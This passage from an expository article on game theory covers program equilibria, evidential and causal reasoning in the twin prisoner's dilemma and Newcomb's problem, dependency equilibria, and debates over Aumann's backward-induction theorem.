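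Nigel Howard's metagames, published in 1971, avoid these circles by building commitments in levels. In the single dilemma, Player 2 first chooses one of four policies for responding to Player 1's move. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome, as in Hume's story of the farmers. At the next level, Player 1 chooses one of 16 policies for responding to Player 2's policy. Mutual cooperation is now possible in equilibrium. Player 2's policy is to copy Player 1's move, and Player 1's is to cooperate if Player 2's policy is to copy and to defect otherwise. Player 1 gets 2 by cooperating with a copier and would get 1 by defecting. If Player 2 chose any other policy, Player 1 would defect, and Player 2 would get at most 1.

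In this arrangement, Player 2 has to respond to Player 1's move, and Player 1 has to respond to Player 2's whole policy, including what Player 2 would have done after a move that Player 1 does not make. Seeing moves is therefore not enough. Kalai and colleagues suggest that Howard's model found few applications because it is complex.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, modeled such policies as computer programs. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. In the single dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate, and neither gains by switching, because a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 article by a different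 Howard, J. V. Howard.

The same device works in the repeated dilemma. Suppose each program cooperates in all *N* rounds if the texts match and defects in all of them otherwise. A player who wants to defect only in the last round has to submit a different text, which the other program detects before round one, so that player gets at most *N* instead of 2*N*. Nemoto and Gagen's copiers lack this protection because they respond to past moves, and the game ends before they can respond to a defection in the last round.

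Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs. If a combination of independently randomised strategies gives each player at least their minmax payoff, some program equilibrium of the one-shot game produces it, because if a player submits a different program text, the other programs can limit that player to their minmax payoff. Gagen's outcome (4, 3) qualifies, since each player's minmax payoff in that game is 2. The human players don't need to see each other's programs in advance, but the programs must be able to read each other, and nobody may change a program after submitting it.

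Kalai and colleagues generalise this to any kind of commitment device in a two-player game. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, both cooperate. Each lawyer has to know the other's type. To avoid circularity, the model lets a device respond only to the other player's device, not to the move that device chooses.

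Commitment is also voluntary in Kalai and colleagues' model. A player can always decline to use a device and simply choose a move, which the other player's device then cannot identify. This is how the model represents playing the original game. In the divorce example, a spouse without a lawyer gets at most 1 against a flexible lawyer, so both spouses have a reason to hire a lawyer.

Their theorem covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's, including those that require the players to coordinate their randomisation. Suppose two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. Players who give way independently with the same probability can average at most 3.125 each, when that probability is 3/8. If a lottery instead picked one player to fight and the other to give way, with equal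 chances, each would average 5. The devices run such a lottery, which both players control jointly and neither can bias. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends such results to players with private information, who can make revealing it conditional on the other player's commitment.

Cooperation based on matching texts is fragile, because a program with one extra space would fail Tennenholtz's test even if it always behaved in the same way. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason and studies programs that run the other player's program instead of comparing texts. These programs treat any two opponents the same if they act the same.

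Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *ε* and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. Each level of simulation has a chance *ε* of ending the chain, so two such programs eventually stop and cooperate. If another program cooperates with probability *c* against this one, its owner's expected payoff is

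1 + 2*ε* + *c*(1 − 2*ε*).

This rises with *c* when *ε* is below 1/2, so the best reply is to cooperate with certainty, which gives a payoff of 2.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with each level of simulation corresponding to an earlier round. Tit for tat cannot respond to a defection in the last round, but this program can respond to a planned defection because it can base its only move on what the other program is going to do.

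## What if one player's choice is evidence about the other's?

Tennenholtz's programs cooperate because they can read each other and nobody can change them. Some philosophers think two people could have a reason to cooperate just because they think alike, even though each is free to defect and neither can see the other's plan. A player who knows that the other reasons in the same way can treat their own choice as evidence about the other's.

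### The twin dilemma

In the extreme case, the other player is an exact replica who necessarily makes the same move. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lawrence Davis's 1977 work as a sympathetic presentation of the argument that each player should therefore cooperate.

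Most players are not replicas. Let *r* be the probability that Player 2 makes the same move as Player 1, whichever move that is. Player 1's expected payoffs are

cooperate: *r* × 2 + (1 − *r*) × 0 = 2*r*

defect: *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 3 = 3 − 2*r*.

Cooperating is better if *r* is above 3/4. If *r* is 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. If *r* is 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8.

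This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which weights each outcome by its probability given the move under consideration. Player 1's two moves need not be equally good evidence, so let *p* be the probability that Player 2 cooperates if Player 1 cooperates, and *q* the probability that Player 2 cooperates if Player 1 defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 1 + 2*q*, so cooperating is better if *p* − *q* is above 1/2. If Player 2 is a generous person for whom *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.9, Player 1 should defect, for 2.8 instead of 1.9, because Player 1's choice is almost no evidence about Player 2's.

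In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter called players "super-rational" if they take into account that the others are super-rational too (quoted in Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014, *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*). In a symmetric game, such players expect to reach the same answer, so they look for the strategy that is best if everyone uses it. If both players independently cooperate with probability *c*, each has an expected payoff of 1 + *c*, so they should cooperate with certainty. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, each player's expected payoff would be 1 + 3*c* − 2*c*². The best common strategy would then be to cooperate with probability 3/4, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.125.

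Symmetry alone does not establish that players will cooperate. Schmidt-Petri argues that two players who maximise their payoffs will behave alike because the dilemma is symmetric, whether they play it once or repeatedly. But they would also behave alike if both defected. Spohn therefore objects that the argument from similarity assumes its conclusion unless a theory of rationality explains why the players would cooperate.

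### Newcomb's problem

The disagreement over the twin dilemma closely resembles one over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick popularised among philosophers. A person sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either a million dollars or nothing, and can take either the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left the box empty.

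The two puzzles are really one, according to Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Suppose each of two prisoners can take $1,000, and each gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking the thousand counts as defecting. The remaining difference is that the million depends on the other prisoner's choice instead of a prediction, and Lewis argued that this difference is inessential:

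1. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction. It is enough that some process takes place whose result could support one.
3. The best such process is to put a replica of the chooser in the same situation and see what the replica does. The most readily available replica is the other prisoner.

Lewis showed that evidential reasoning can favour declining the thousand even if the other prisoner is a poor replica. If *k* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the replica's average reliability only has to be above (1 + *k*)/2. With Lewis's dollar amounts, this is 0.5005, barely better than chance. In the dilemma used here, a player gains 1 by defecting and 2 if the other player cooperates, so *k* is 1/2 and the threshold is again 3/4.

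### Working backwards with a twin

Now suppose the players repeat the dilemma *N* times, and after every history each believes the other will match their current move with the same probability *r*. In the last round, both cooperate if *r* is above 3/4 and defect if it is below. Their expected payoff from that round is the same after every history, so in every earlier round they again compare 2*r* with 3 − 2*r*.

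Backward induction therefore leaves one path, which is cooperation throughout if *r* is above 3/4 and defection throughout if it is below. (If *r* is exactly 3/4, the moves tie in every round.) Above the threshold, players cooperate even in the last round, where nobody can punish a defection. The recursion is the same as in the standard argument, and players can still change any one move while keeping their others fixed. But the standard argument holds the other player's current move fixed when comparing cooperation with defection, while evidential reasoning forecasts that move differently for each option.

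The assumption that *r* stays the same is strong, because players who have just made different moves have evidence that they do not think alike. Suppose Player 1 believes there is a 0.4 probability that Player 2 is an exact replica and a 0.6 probability that Player 2 tosses a fair coin in every round. Then *r* is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and Player 1 defects in round one. If the moves match, the probability that Player 2 is a replica rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. This raises *r* to about 0.79, so Player 1 cooperates in round two and keeps cooperating as long as the moves match. After any mismatch, *r* falls to 1/2 and Player 1 defects for the rest of the game.

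In this example, Player 1's move doesn't affect the chance of a match, so backward induction remains simple and still gives one plan. But if both players have these beliefs and are in fact replicas, they defect once and then cooperate to the end.

### The other choice is already fixed

Lewis thought that a prisoner should defect, no matter how similar the two prisoners are or how certain they are that they will decide alike. One prisoner's choice doesn't affect the other's, and each does better by defecting whether the other cooperates or defects.

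Causal decision theory builds this reasoning into the calculation. It replaces the probability that Player 2 cooperates *given* Player 1's move with the probability that Player 2 *would* cooperate if Player 1 made that move. If neither choice affects the other, this probability is the same whichever move Player 1 makes, so defecting is always better by 1. Causal reasoning therefore gives the standard path whatever the value of *r*.

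Evidential reasoners can point out that twins who accept their argument get 2 each, while twins who accept Lewis's get 1 each. The title of Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* is the same taunt, aimed at people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Lewis wrote that these people believe they have no choice between taking the million and leaving it, whether or not it is waiting for them. The other player's cooperation in the dilemma corresponds to the million. On Lewis's view, a cooperator whose twin also cooperates would have got 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

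Leslie (1991) answered Lewis with the example of a person who has an exact double in the other half of the universe. To kill a bird there, the person only has to throw a stone here, because the double will do the same. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that it works as well as true causation for getting things done.

Leslie and Lewis disagree about counterfactual independence. Leslie believes that if the person had acted differently, the double would have too, while Lewis believes that the other prisoner would have done the same. Leslie's view is more plausible for a perfect double, who could not have acted differently from the original. It is much harder to believe for two ordinary people who happen to agree 80% of the time.

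### Dependency equilibria

Spohn accepts that backward induction is valid under suitable conditions and that, with enough common knowledge, it leads rational players to defect in every round. He thinks this conclusion refutes the underlying theory of rationality. He changes the theory of the single round from which the recursion starts, rather than looking for a fault in the recursion itself.

Spohn's equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over both players' moves. Let *p*(*b*|*a*) be the probability of Player 2's move *b* given Player 1's move *a*. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for every move *a* that has positive probability and every alternative *a*′,

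Σ over *b* of *p*(*b*|*a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ over *b* of *p*(*b*|*a*′) × *u*(*a*′, *b*),

and the same holds for Player 2. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers disobeying keeps the forecast that came with the recommendation. In a dependency equilibrium, the forecast changes along with the move. If a move has probability zero, the probabilities given that move are undefined. Spohn therefore considers a sequence of distributions that give every move a positive probability and approach the equilibrium, and requires the inequality to hold in the limit.

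If both moves have positive probability in the single dilemma, they must be equally good, so *p* − *q* must be exactly 1/2, the threshold found above. One equilibrium of this kind is:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Each player matches the other with probability 3/4 and expects 1.5 from either move. This is one of a family of equilibria in which each player cooperates with probability *x*. Given that one player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2. Given that one defects, the other cooperates with probability *x*/2. Each player expects 1 + *x*. The family runs from mutual defection at *x* = 0 to mutual cooperation at *x* = 1. In a second, lopsided family, the players' expected payoffs add up to 3, and at the extreme one player gets 2 and the other 1.

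Mutual cooperation qualifies because one player's defection would be evidence that the other is defecting too. Suppose the players almost always both cooperate, rarely both defect, and far more rarely make different choices. A player who defects should then expect a payoff of 1 from mutual defection instead of 2 from mutual cooperation.

Dependency equilibria therefore allow cooperation in the dilemma but do not require it. If players can be in any of these equilibria in each round of a repeated dilemma, backward induction no longer gives a single path, since they could repeat mutual cooperation or mutual defection to the end. The twin argument gave a single path only because *r* was fixed in advance. In Spohn's theory, the dependence between the players is part of the equilibrium, and many degrees of dependence are possible.

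Mathematicians have since studied how large these sets of equilibria are. Irem Portakal and Bernd Sturmfels described the equations they satisfy in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022), and *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) provides software to compute them. The exact definition matters when some moves have probability zero. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two moves each is a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition, but not always under a slightly stricter one.

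*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) places Nash and dependency equilibria at opposite ends of a scale. Nash equilibria of a typical game are isolated points, while the set described by Spohn's equations has many dimensions. The equilibria in between use a graph to specify which players' choices may depend on each other. In research on learning agents, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines "embedded equilibria" inspired by Spohn's and proves that they include every dependency equilibrium once agents have a correlation device.

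Spohn admits that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", because each player's move appears to depend on the other's, which would require a causal loop. He answers that two events can be correlated because they share a cause, as Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle suggests. A player's beliefs, desires and view of the game cause that player's action, and something earlier may have shaped both players' views. Ordinary decision theory describes a player's view of the situation but does not treat that view as a cause of the player's action. Spohn proposes "reflexive" models that do, so players can also consider the other effects of their view.

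In Spohn's account, the players are free to break this "entanglement" and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. A common cause explains how their choices can be correlated without a loop, but Lewis already assumed that the choices were correlated and still recommended defecting. Spohn therefore also needs to show why a player who would gain 1 by breaking the entanglement alone should maintain it. His 2007 paper only outlines an answer, based on a theory of commitment without external sanctions.

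### Perfect prediction

The twin argument does not apply to the centipede game. When Player 2 chooses, they already know that Player 1 continued, so their own choice gives them no new evidence about that move. An evidential reasoner who expects Player 1 to stop next would therefore stop now and get 3 instead of 2.

Fourny and colleagues make the stronger assumption that each player believes the others have correctly foreseen the whole game and would also have foreseen any different choice. They find the outcome by applying two principles from the start of the game. First, an outcome is impossible if foreseeing it would lead a player to make a move that guarantees them more, because that move would falsify the forecast. Second, a player makes a move if every remaining outcome after it is better for them than every remaining outcome after the other moves.

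In the three-move centipede, the principles work as follows:

1. Suppose the players foresee that Player 2 will stop, for (1, 3). Player 1 could get 2 by stopping at once and would do so, which would make the forecast false. This outcome is impossible.
2. The other outcomes that can follow if Player 1 continues give Player 1 either 4 or 3. Both are better than 2, so Player 1 continues.
3. Player 2's only remaining possibility is to continue.
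4. Player 1 prefers 4 to 3 and stops, so the payoffs are (4, 2).

Player 2 gives up a payoff of 3 for one of 2, reasoning that if they had been going to stop, Player 1 would have foreseen it and ended the game at once. A player who considers a different move supposes that earlier moves would have been different too, instead of holding the other player's strategy fixed. Fourny and colleagues argue that counterfactual dependence can exist without causal dependence, so Player 1's move can depend counterfactually on Player 2's even though Player 2 cannot change the past.

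Every finite game with perfect information, no chance moves and no ties has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for both players. Finding this equilibrium requires no assumption about what players would do at unreached histories, so it gives a unique path without backward induction.

The result is less attractive in Hume's story of the farmers, where the same principles lead Player 2 to help after Player 1 has refused. Player 1 would never help if Player 2 were going to refuse in return, because Player 1 would get 0 and could get at least 1 by refusing. So if Player 1 helps, Player 2 must help back, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 2. Mutual refusal is then also impossible, because Player 1 would foresee it and help instead. The only possible outcome after a refusal is that Player 2 helps anyway. This gives Player 1 a payoff of 3, so Player 1 refuses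 and Player 2 gets 0.

Player 2 could have secured a payoff of 1 by refusing, no matter what Player 1 did. Fourny and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium does not always make both players better off than backward induction does. Lewis's objection is also especially strong here, because Player 2 can see that Player 1 has refused, and helping cannot change that.

Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) later extended the idea to games with hidden or simultaneous moves. A game with simultaneous moves has at most one such equilibrium and may have none. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of elimination leads to mutual cooperation. A player who cooperates alone gets 0 but could secure at least 1 by defecting, so the two outcomes with different moves are impossible. Of the remaining outcomes, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection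 gives each only 1.

### Translucent players

A player may also suspect that the other will notice if they change their mind. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Each firm discusses its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. If a firm expects its rival to respond to a leaked plan to sue by suing too, it may prefer to cooperate.

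Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, calculate when this can sustain cooperation in a single dilemma. Suppose Player 1 intends to cooperate and believes that Player 2 will cooperate with probability *β*. If Player 1 switches to defection, Player 2 will notice with probability *α* and defect too. The chance that Player 2 cooperates then falls to (1 − *α*)*β*. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 2*β* and defecting 1 + 2(1 − *α*)*β*, so Player 1 cooperates if *αβ* is at least 1/2. A player who is sure that the other intends to cooperate needs at least an even chance of detection. The choice again depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, but here the gap comes from Player 2's reaction to Player 1's change of plan.

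Halpern and Pass replace the unilateral deviation with a function that specifies what the situation would be if a given player switched to a given strategy. The other players' strategies may also be different in that situation. A player is rational if no switch would raise their expected payoff, given their beliefs about what the situation would be after each switch. If the function never changes the other players' strategies or beliefs, the theory reduces to the standard one.

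Without any restriction on this function, very little is irrational. Halpern and Pass assume that all players are rational, that each believes the others would remain rational even if that player switched strategies, and so on for beliefs about beliefs. A strategy is then excluded only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. Players can repeat this test on the remaining strategies, which can leave only one. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to *k*. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever names the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields at most 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5. Once both players rule out 1, the same argument rules out 2, and so on until only *k* is left.

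In the repeated dilemma, however, this test excludes no strategies, because every strategy earns at least 2*N* against a player who always cooperates, and no strategy can guarantee more than *N*. If the players also know each other's strategies, Halpern and Pass's result requires only that each player get at least *N*. Constant cooperation and constant defection both meet this condition, as do many paths that mix the two.

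Causal decision theorists can accept this kind of cooperation, because Player 2 reacts to something Player 1 does. Whether it is reasonable depends on whether players can detect each other's intentions. They cannot do so in anonymous experiments played over computers. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people still bring beliefs to the laboratory from everyday life, where a guilty look can reveal their intentions.

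## Does common knowledge of rationality force the backward-induction path?

The usual defence of backward induction concerns players who have no unusual reason to leave the standard path, such as expecting a twin to match them or knowing that they may reveal their intentions. It assumes common knowledge of rationality, which means that the players are all rational, they all know this, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end. This seems to let each player predict the later moves, as backward induction requires. A rational player will choose well at the last move, the player before can rely on this, and so on back to the start.

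Samet (1993) reported that some theorists thought common knowledge of rationality was possible in games of perfect information and implied backward induction, while others thought it was impossible. Robert Aumann then stated the first view precisely and proved it in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995).

### Aumann's theorem

The theorem covers finite games of perfect information without ties. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out the model and the proof. The model has a set of possible states, each of which specifies a complete strategy for every player. A player can tell some states apart but not others, and knows a fact if it is true in every state the player cannot rule out. All players know their own strategies.

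Let *u*ᵢ(*h*, *s*) be player *i*'s payoff if play starts from history *h* and follows the strategies *s*. Player *i* is rational if, for every history *h* at which *i* might have to move and every alternative strategy *t*,

*i* does not know that *u*ᵢ(*h*, *s* with *i* switching to *t*) > *u*ᵢ(*h*, *s*).

This rationality condition is weak in that players only have to avoid a plan they know to be worse than another, not maximise an expected payoff. But it is also very demanding, because it applies even at histories that the player knows will never occur.

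Aumann proved that in every state with common knowledge of rationality, the players' strategies are the ones that backward induction gives. In the three-move centipede, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose Player 1 plans to continue at the last move. Player 1 knows this plan, and so knows that stopping there would give 4 instead of 3. A rational Player 1 therefore plans to stop.
2. Player 2 knows that Player 1 is rational, and so knows that Player 1 would stop at the last move. If Player 2 planned to continue, Player 2 would know that stopping gives 3 instead of 2. Player 2 therefore plans to stop.
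3. Player 1 knows that Player 2 is rational and knows that Player 2 knows the same of Player 1. Player 1 therefore knows that Player 2 would stop, which makes continuing worth 1 and stopping worth 2. Player 1 stops.

The same argument works in longer games. Each earlier move requires one more layer of knowledge about knowledge, so the three-move game needs two layers and a 100-move centipede needs 99. Common knowledge includes every layer, so it is enough for any finite game. Common knowledge of rationality can also hold, for example in a model with a single state in which everyone follows backward induction. Every player there knows everything that is true in the model, and none knows of a better plan.

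Vestergaard, Lescanne and Ono (2006), in *The Inductive and Modal Proof Theory of Aumann's Theorem on Rationality*, checked the theorem with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They traced its validity in part to the principle that whatever a player knows is true. So there is little doubt about the logic, and the dispute is about the second step, in which Player 2's plan is judged by what Player 2 knew before the game began. Under common knowledge of rationality, Player 2 also knew that Player 1 would stop at once and that Player 2 would never have to move.

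### Binmore's objection

In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, the economist Ken Binmore argues that a rational player stays on the backward-induction path because of what would happen after leaving it. But a player who left the path would be acting irrationally, and the others would be foolish to ignore this evidence of irrationality when they responded. According to Binmore, Aumann insisted that his conclusions do not cover what players would do off the path. Binmore replies that Aumann's conclusions then cannot establish that staying on the path is rational.

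Binmore's example is a second Nash equilibrium of the three-move centipede, in which Player 1 stops at once and Player 2 would continue with probability 1/3. With the payoffs used here, continuing is then worth 2 to Player 1, the same as stopping, so continuing would be equally rational. Player 2's plan also makes sense if Player 2 would take a first "continue" as a sign that Player 1 may blunder. If Player 2 then puts the chance of a second "continue" at 1/3, continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 5 = 3 to Player 2, the same as stopping. Binmore thinks that this equilibrium, not the subgame-perfect one, matters in the centipede.

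He also doubts that more formal work will help. In his view, the analytical issues "lie entirely on the surface", and the hard part is choosing a model that leaves nothing important out.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, describes the objection as follows. Player 1 is supposed to stop because of what the players would do if Player 1 continued. But if Player 1 continued, rationality would no longer be common knowledge, and the reason for stopping would disappear. Aumann calls the objection unsound, referring to an earlier reply to Binmore, and then offers a way around it by separating two kinds of rationality.

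### Substantive and material rationality

The 1995 theorem uses substantive rationality, which requires a player to choose well at every history where they might have to move. Material rationality requires this only at the histories that actually occur, so a materially rational player may plan anything for histories that are not reached.

Common knowledge of material rationality does not lead to the backward-induction path in every game. In Selten's chain store game with one town, if everyone knows that the store would fight and that the competitor will stay out, then staying out is rational for the competitor, because entering would bring 0 instead of 1. The store never has to move, so its plan to fight does not make it materially irrational. Under backward induction, however, the competitor would enter.

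In the centipede game, however, Aumann proves that common knowledge of material rationality is enough to force the backward-induction path. The proof examines how far play can go in any state where this common knowledge holds.

1. Play cannot go past the last move, because Player 1 would be taking 3 instead of 4.
2. Everyone therefore knows that if play reaches the last move, it ends there with (4, 2). If Player 2 continued, Player 2 would know that this brings 2 instead of 3. So play cannot reach the last move.
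3. Everyone therefore knows that if play reaches Player 2, it ends there with (1, 3). If Player 1 continued, Player 1 would know that this brings 1 instead of 2. So play cannot reach Player 2.

This proof resembles the earlier proof that every Nash path of the centipede ends at the first move, but it does not assume that the players are in equilibrium or that anyone would choose rationally at a history that never occurs.

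The theorem does limit what Player 1 can believe about Player 2's reply. Suppose Player 1 were sure that Player 2 would continue. A rational Player 1 would then continue, but Player 2, knowing that Player 1 would stop next, would stop. So Player 1 cannot know that Player 2 would continue. Binmore's equilibrium is consistent with this limit, because Player 1 gives that reply a probability of only 1/3 and in fact stops. The premise rules out only Player 1 continuing, which has probability zero in Binmore's equilibrium too. Binmore is aware of this and maintains that the point matters more than it first appears to. His later *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) argues that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

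The timing of the knowledge matters as well. Rationality is common knowledge at the start of play, but the proof judges each choice by what the player knows when making it. Aumann shows with three states that the result fails if we judge choices by what players knew at the start:

| State | Player 1's plan | Player 2's plan | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Continue, then stop | Continue | 4, 2 |
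| β | Stop, but would continue at the last move | Continue | 2, 0 |
| γ | Stop, but would continue at the last move | Stop | 2, 0 |

At the start, Player 1 cannot tell β from γ and Player 2 cannot tell α from β. In state α, Player 2 continues and gets 2, though stopping would have given 3. But at the start Player 2 does not know that stopping would be better, because in β Player 1 would continue at the last move and Player 2 would get 5. By that standard both players are materially rational in all three states, and this is common knowledge. Once Player 2 has to move, though, β is no longer possible, because in β Player 1 stops at once. Player 2 then knows that the state is α and that continuing is a mistake.

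Aumann says he wrote out a long formal proof of a seemingly simple argument because "this area is very tricky" and he had gone astray in it more than once. Bonanno also uses material rationality, and he avoids hypothetical moves by using models whose states record only the actual play.

### Stalnaker's model

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepted that players must reason about situations they know will never arise, but disagreed about how to model this reasoning. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), he treats it as part of any deliberation about what to do. On his account, a player is rational if, at every history where they might move, their choice would be rational if that history were reached. The player would then know that it had been reached, and might have revised other beliefs too.

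Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, illustrate the difference with another three-move game. Player 1 can stop for (2, 2). Player 2 can then stop for (1, 1). At the last move, Player 1 gets (0, 0) by stopping and (3, 3) by continuing. Backward induction leads both players to continue throughout, which is also the best outcome for both. Four of the model's five states are enough to follow the argument:

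| State | Player 1's first move | Player 2's move | Player 1's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| 2 | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| 3 | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| 4 | Continue | Continue | Continue |

The players can tell all of these states apart, except that Player 2 cannot tell state 2 from state 3. The actual state is state 1, so Player 1 stops immediately and each player gets 2.

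Player 2 is irrational in state 1 by Aumann's definition, because Player 2 knows that Player 1 would continue at the last move and that continuing would therefore give Player 2 a payoff of 3 instead of 1. Common knowledge of rationality in Aumann's sense therefore fails, so the example does not contradict his theorem.

Stalnaker's definition judges each choice in the closest state where the player actually has to make it. For Player 2's move, that is state 2, where Player 2 cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, Player 1 makes the worse choice at the last move, so continuing would bring 0. Player 2 therefore doesn't know that continuing is better, and may rationally stop. For Player 1's last move, the closest state is state 4, where Player 1 takes 3. At the start, Player 1 knows that Player 2 would stop, so continuing is worth 1 and stopping is worth 2. In state 1, it is common knowledge that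 both players are rational in Stalnaker's sense, yet play leaves the backward-induction path at the first move.

Both players know from the outset that Player 1 would continue at the last move, but Player 2 would no longer know this if Player 1 began by continuing. Player 2 might then suspect that Player 1 is irrational and would take 0 instead of 3 at the last move. If Player 2 maximises expected payoffs, stopping is better only if the probability of this is above 2/3. Player 2 could also suppose that Player 1 continued in the hope of getting 3. Stalnaker's definition of rationality doesn't determine which explanation Player 2 should prefer.

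### Halpern's reconciliation

Joseph Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2001) identified the assumption on which the two results differ. Pacuit and Roy list three conditions on the closest state in which play reaches a given history:

- Play does reach the history in that state.
- If play already reaches the history in the actual state, the closest state is the actual one.
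- The players' strategies from that history onwards are the same as in the actual state.

The example satisfies all three conditions. Halpern added a fourth, which requires that any course of later play a player would consider possible at the history is one the player already considered possible in the actual state. The condition still allows a surprise to change the player's view of the past.

If all four conditions hold, common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense implies backward induction. In the example, Player 1 would continue at the last move, and Player 2 knows this. By the fourth condition, Player 2 would still know it after an unexpected first move, and so would continue. Player 1 knows this too and continues at the start. The original model violates the fourth condition because Player 2 would come to consider state 3 possible after ruling it out in state 1.

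Aumann's theorem is a special case in which the converse holds as well, so an unexpected move does not change any player's view of later play. Here, this means that Player 1's earlier and later moves are epistemically independent. Halpern's result therefore traces the apparent contradiction between the two theorems to a disagreement about one assumption. Whether a reasonable player must satisfy that assumption depends on how people should revise their beliefs, which the definition of rationality leaves open. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists Stalnaker, Binmore and Samet among those who conclude that the standard models are incomplete.

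### Games that need less

Stalnaker's players end a game that backward induction would have continued. In the centipede, common knowledge of material rationality rules out the opposite departure, in which players continue a game that backward induction would have ended. Wlodek Rabinowicz calls games like the centipede, where the backward-induction choice at every move is to end the game, BI-terminating.

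In *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998), Rabinowicz responds to what he calls the standard objection to backward induction. Players seem to need to expect that everyone would act rationally at every history, and that everyone would remain confident of this even at histories that only irrational play could reach. Both expectations look unreasonable. Rabinowicz defends backward induction against the objection only for BI-terminating games. In *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999), Broome and Rabinowicz also conclude that the argument is valid for the centipede and that the game will end at its first move.

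Aumann's proof for the centipede helps explain why a weaker assumption is enough in these games. It starts from the furthest point that rational play could reach and moves that point back to the first move. Any player who chooses on the way there has seen only rational moves, and so has no reason yet to doubt that the others are rational.

Even when the backward-induction path ends at the first move, common knowledge of material rationality may not force players to follow it. Suppose Player 1 can stop for (2, 0), Player 2 can then stop for (3, 1), and at the last move Player 1 gets (1, 2) by stopping and (0, 0) by continuing. Under backward induction, Player 1 would stop at the last move, so Player 2 would continue to get 2, and Player 1 therefore stops at once. But suppose everyone knows that Player 1 will continue at the first move, that Player 2 will stop, and that Player 1 would have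 continued at the last move. Player 1 then gets 3 by continuing instead of 2 by stopping, and Player 2 gets 1 by stopping instead of 0 by continuing. Both are materially rational, because Player 1's only bad choice is at the last move, which is never reached. This game is not BI-terminating, since Player 2 would continue under backward induction.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defection just leads to the next round. Yet common knowledge of material rationality still forces the backward-induction path, because the proof that the game has only one Nash path carries over. In the last round in which this common knowledge allows anyone to cooperate, a player knows that nobody will cooperate afterwards, and so knows that defecting from then on would bring more. Cooperating in that round would therefore be irrational.

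In both main games, then, the argument requires knowledge in the strict sense but no assumption about rationality at unreached histories. Aumann notes that his centipede theorem still holds if rational players maximise expected payoffs, provided that "knowledge" means absolute certainty and not just belief with probability 1. Such a belief can be false, and a player who discovers this has to revise it.

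Rabinowicz did not think his restricted defence could rescue the general one. In *Backward induction in games* (2000), he says that Thorsten Clausing's logical reconstruction of Aumann's 1995 argument makes very clear what is wrong with that argument, although Clausing had not meant to show this.

### One choice or many?

In *Common Knowledge of Rationality in Extensive Games*, De Bruin (2008) criticizes both sides. He distinguishes two interpretations of a game tree. On the first, playing the game is a single event in which each player chooses a whole strategy. On the second, players make a series of decisions at different times and may learn something between one decision and the next.

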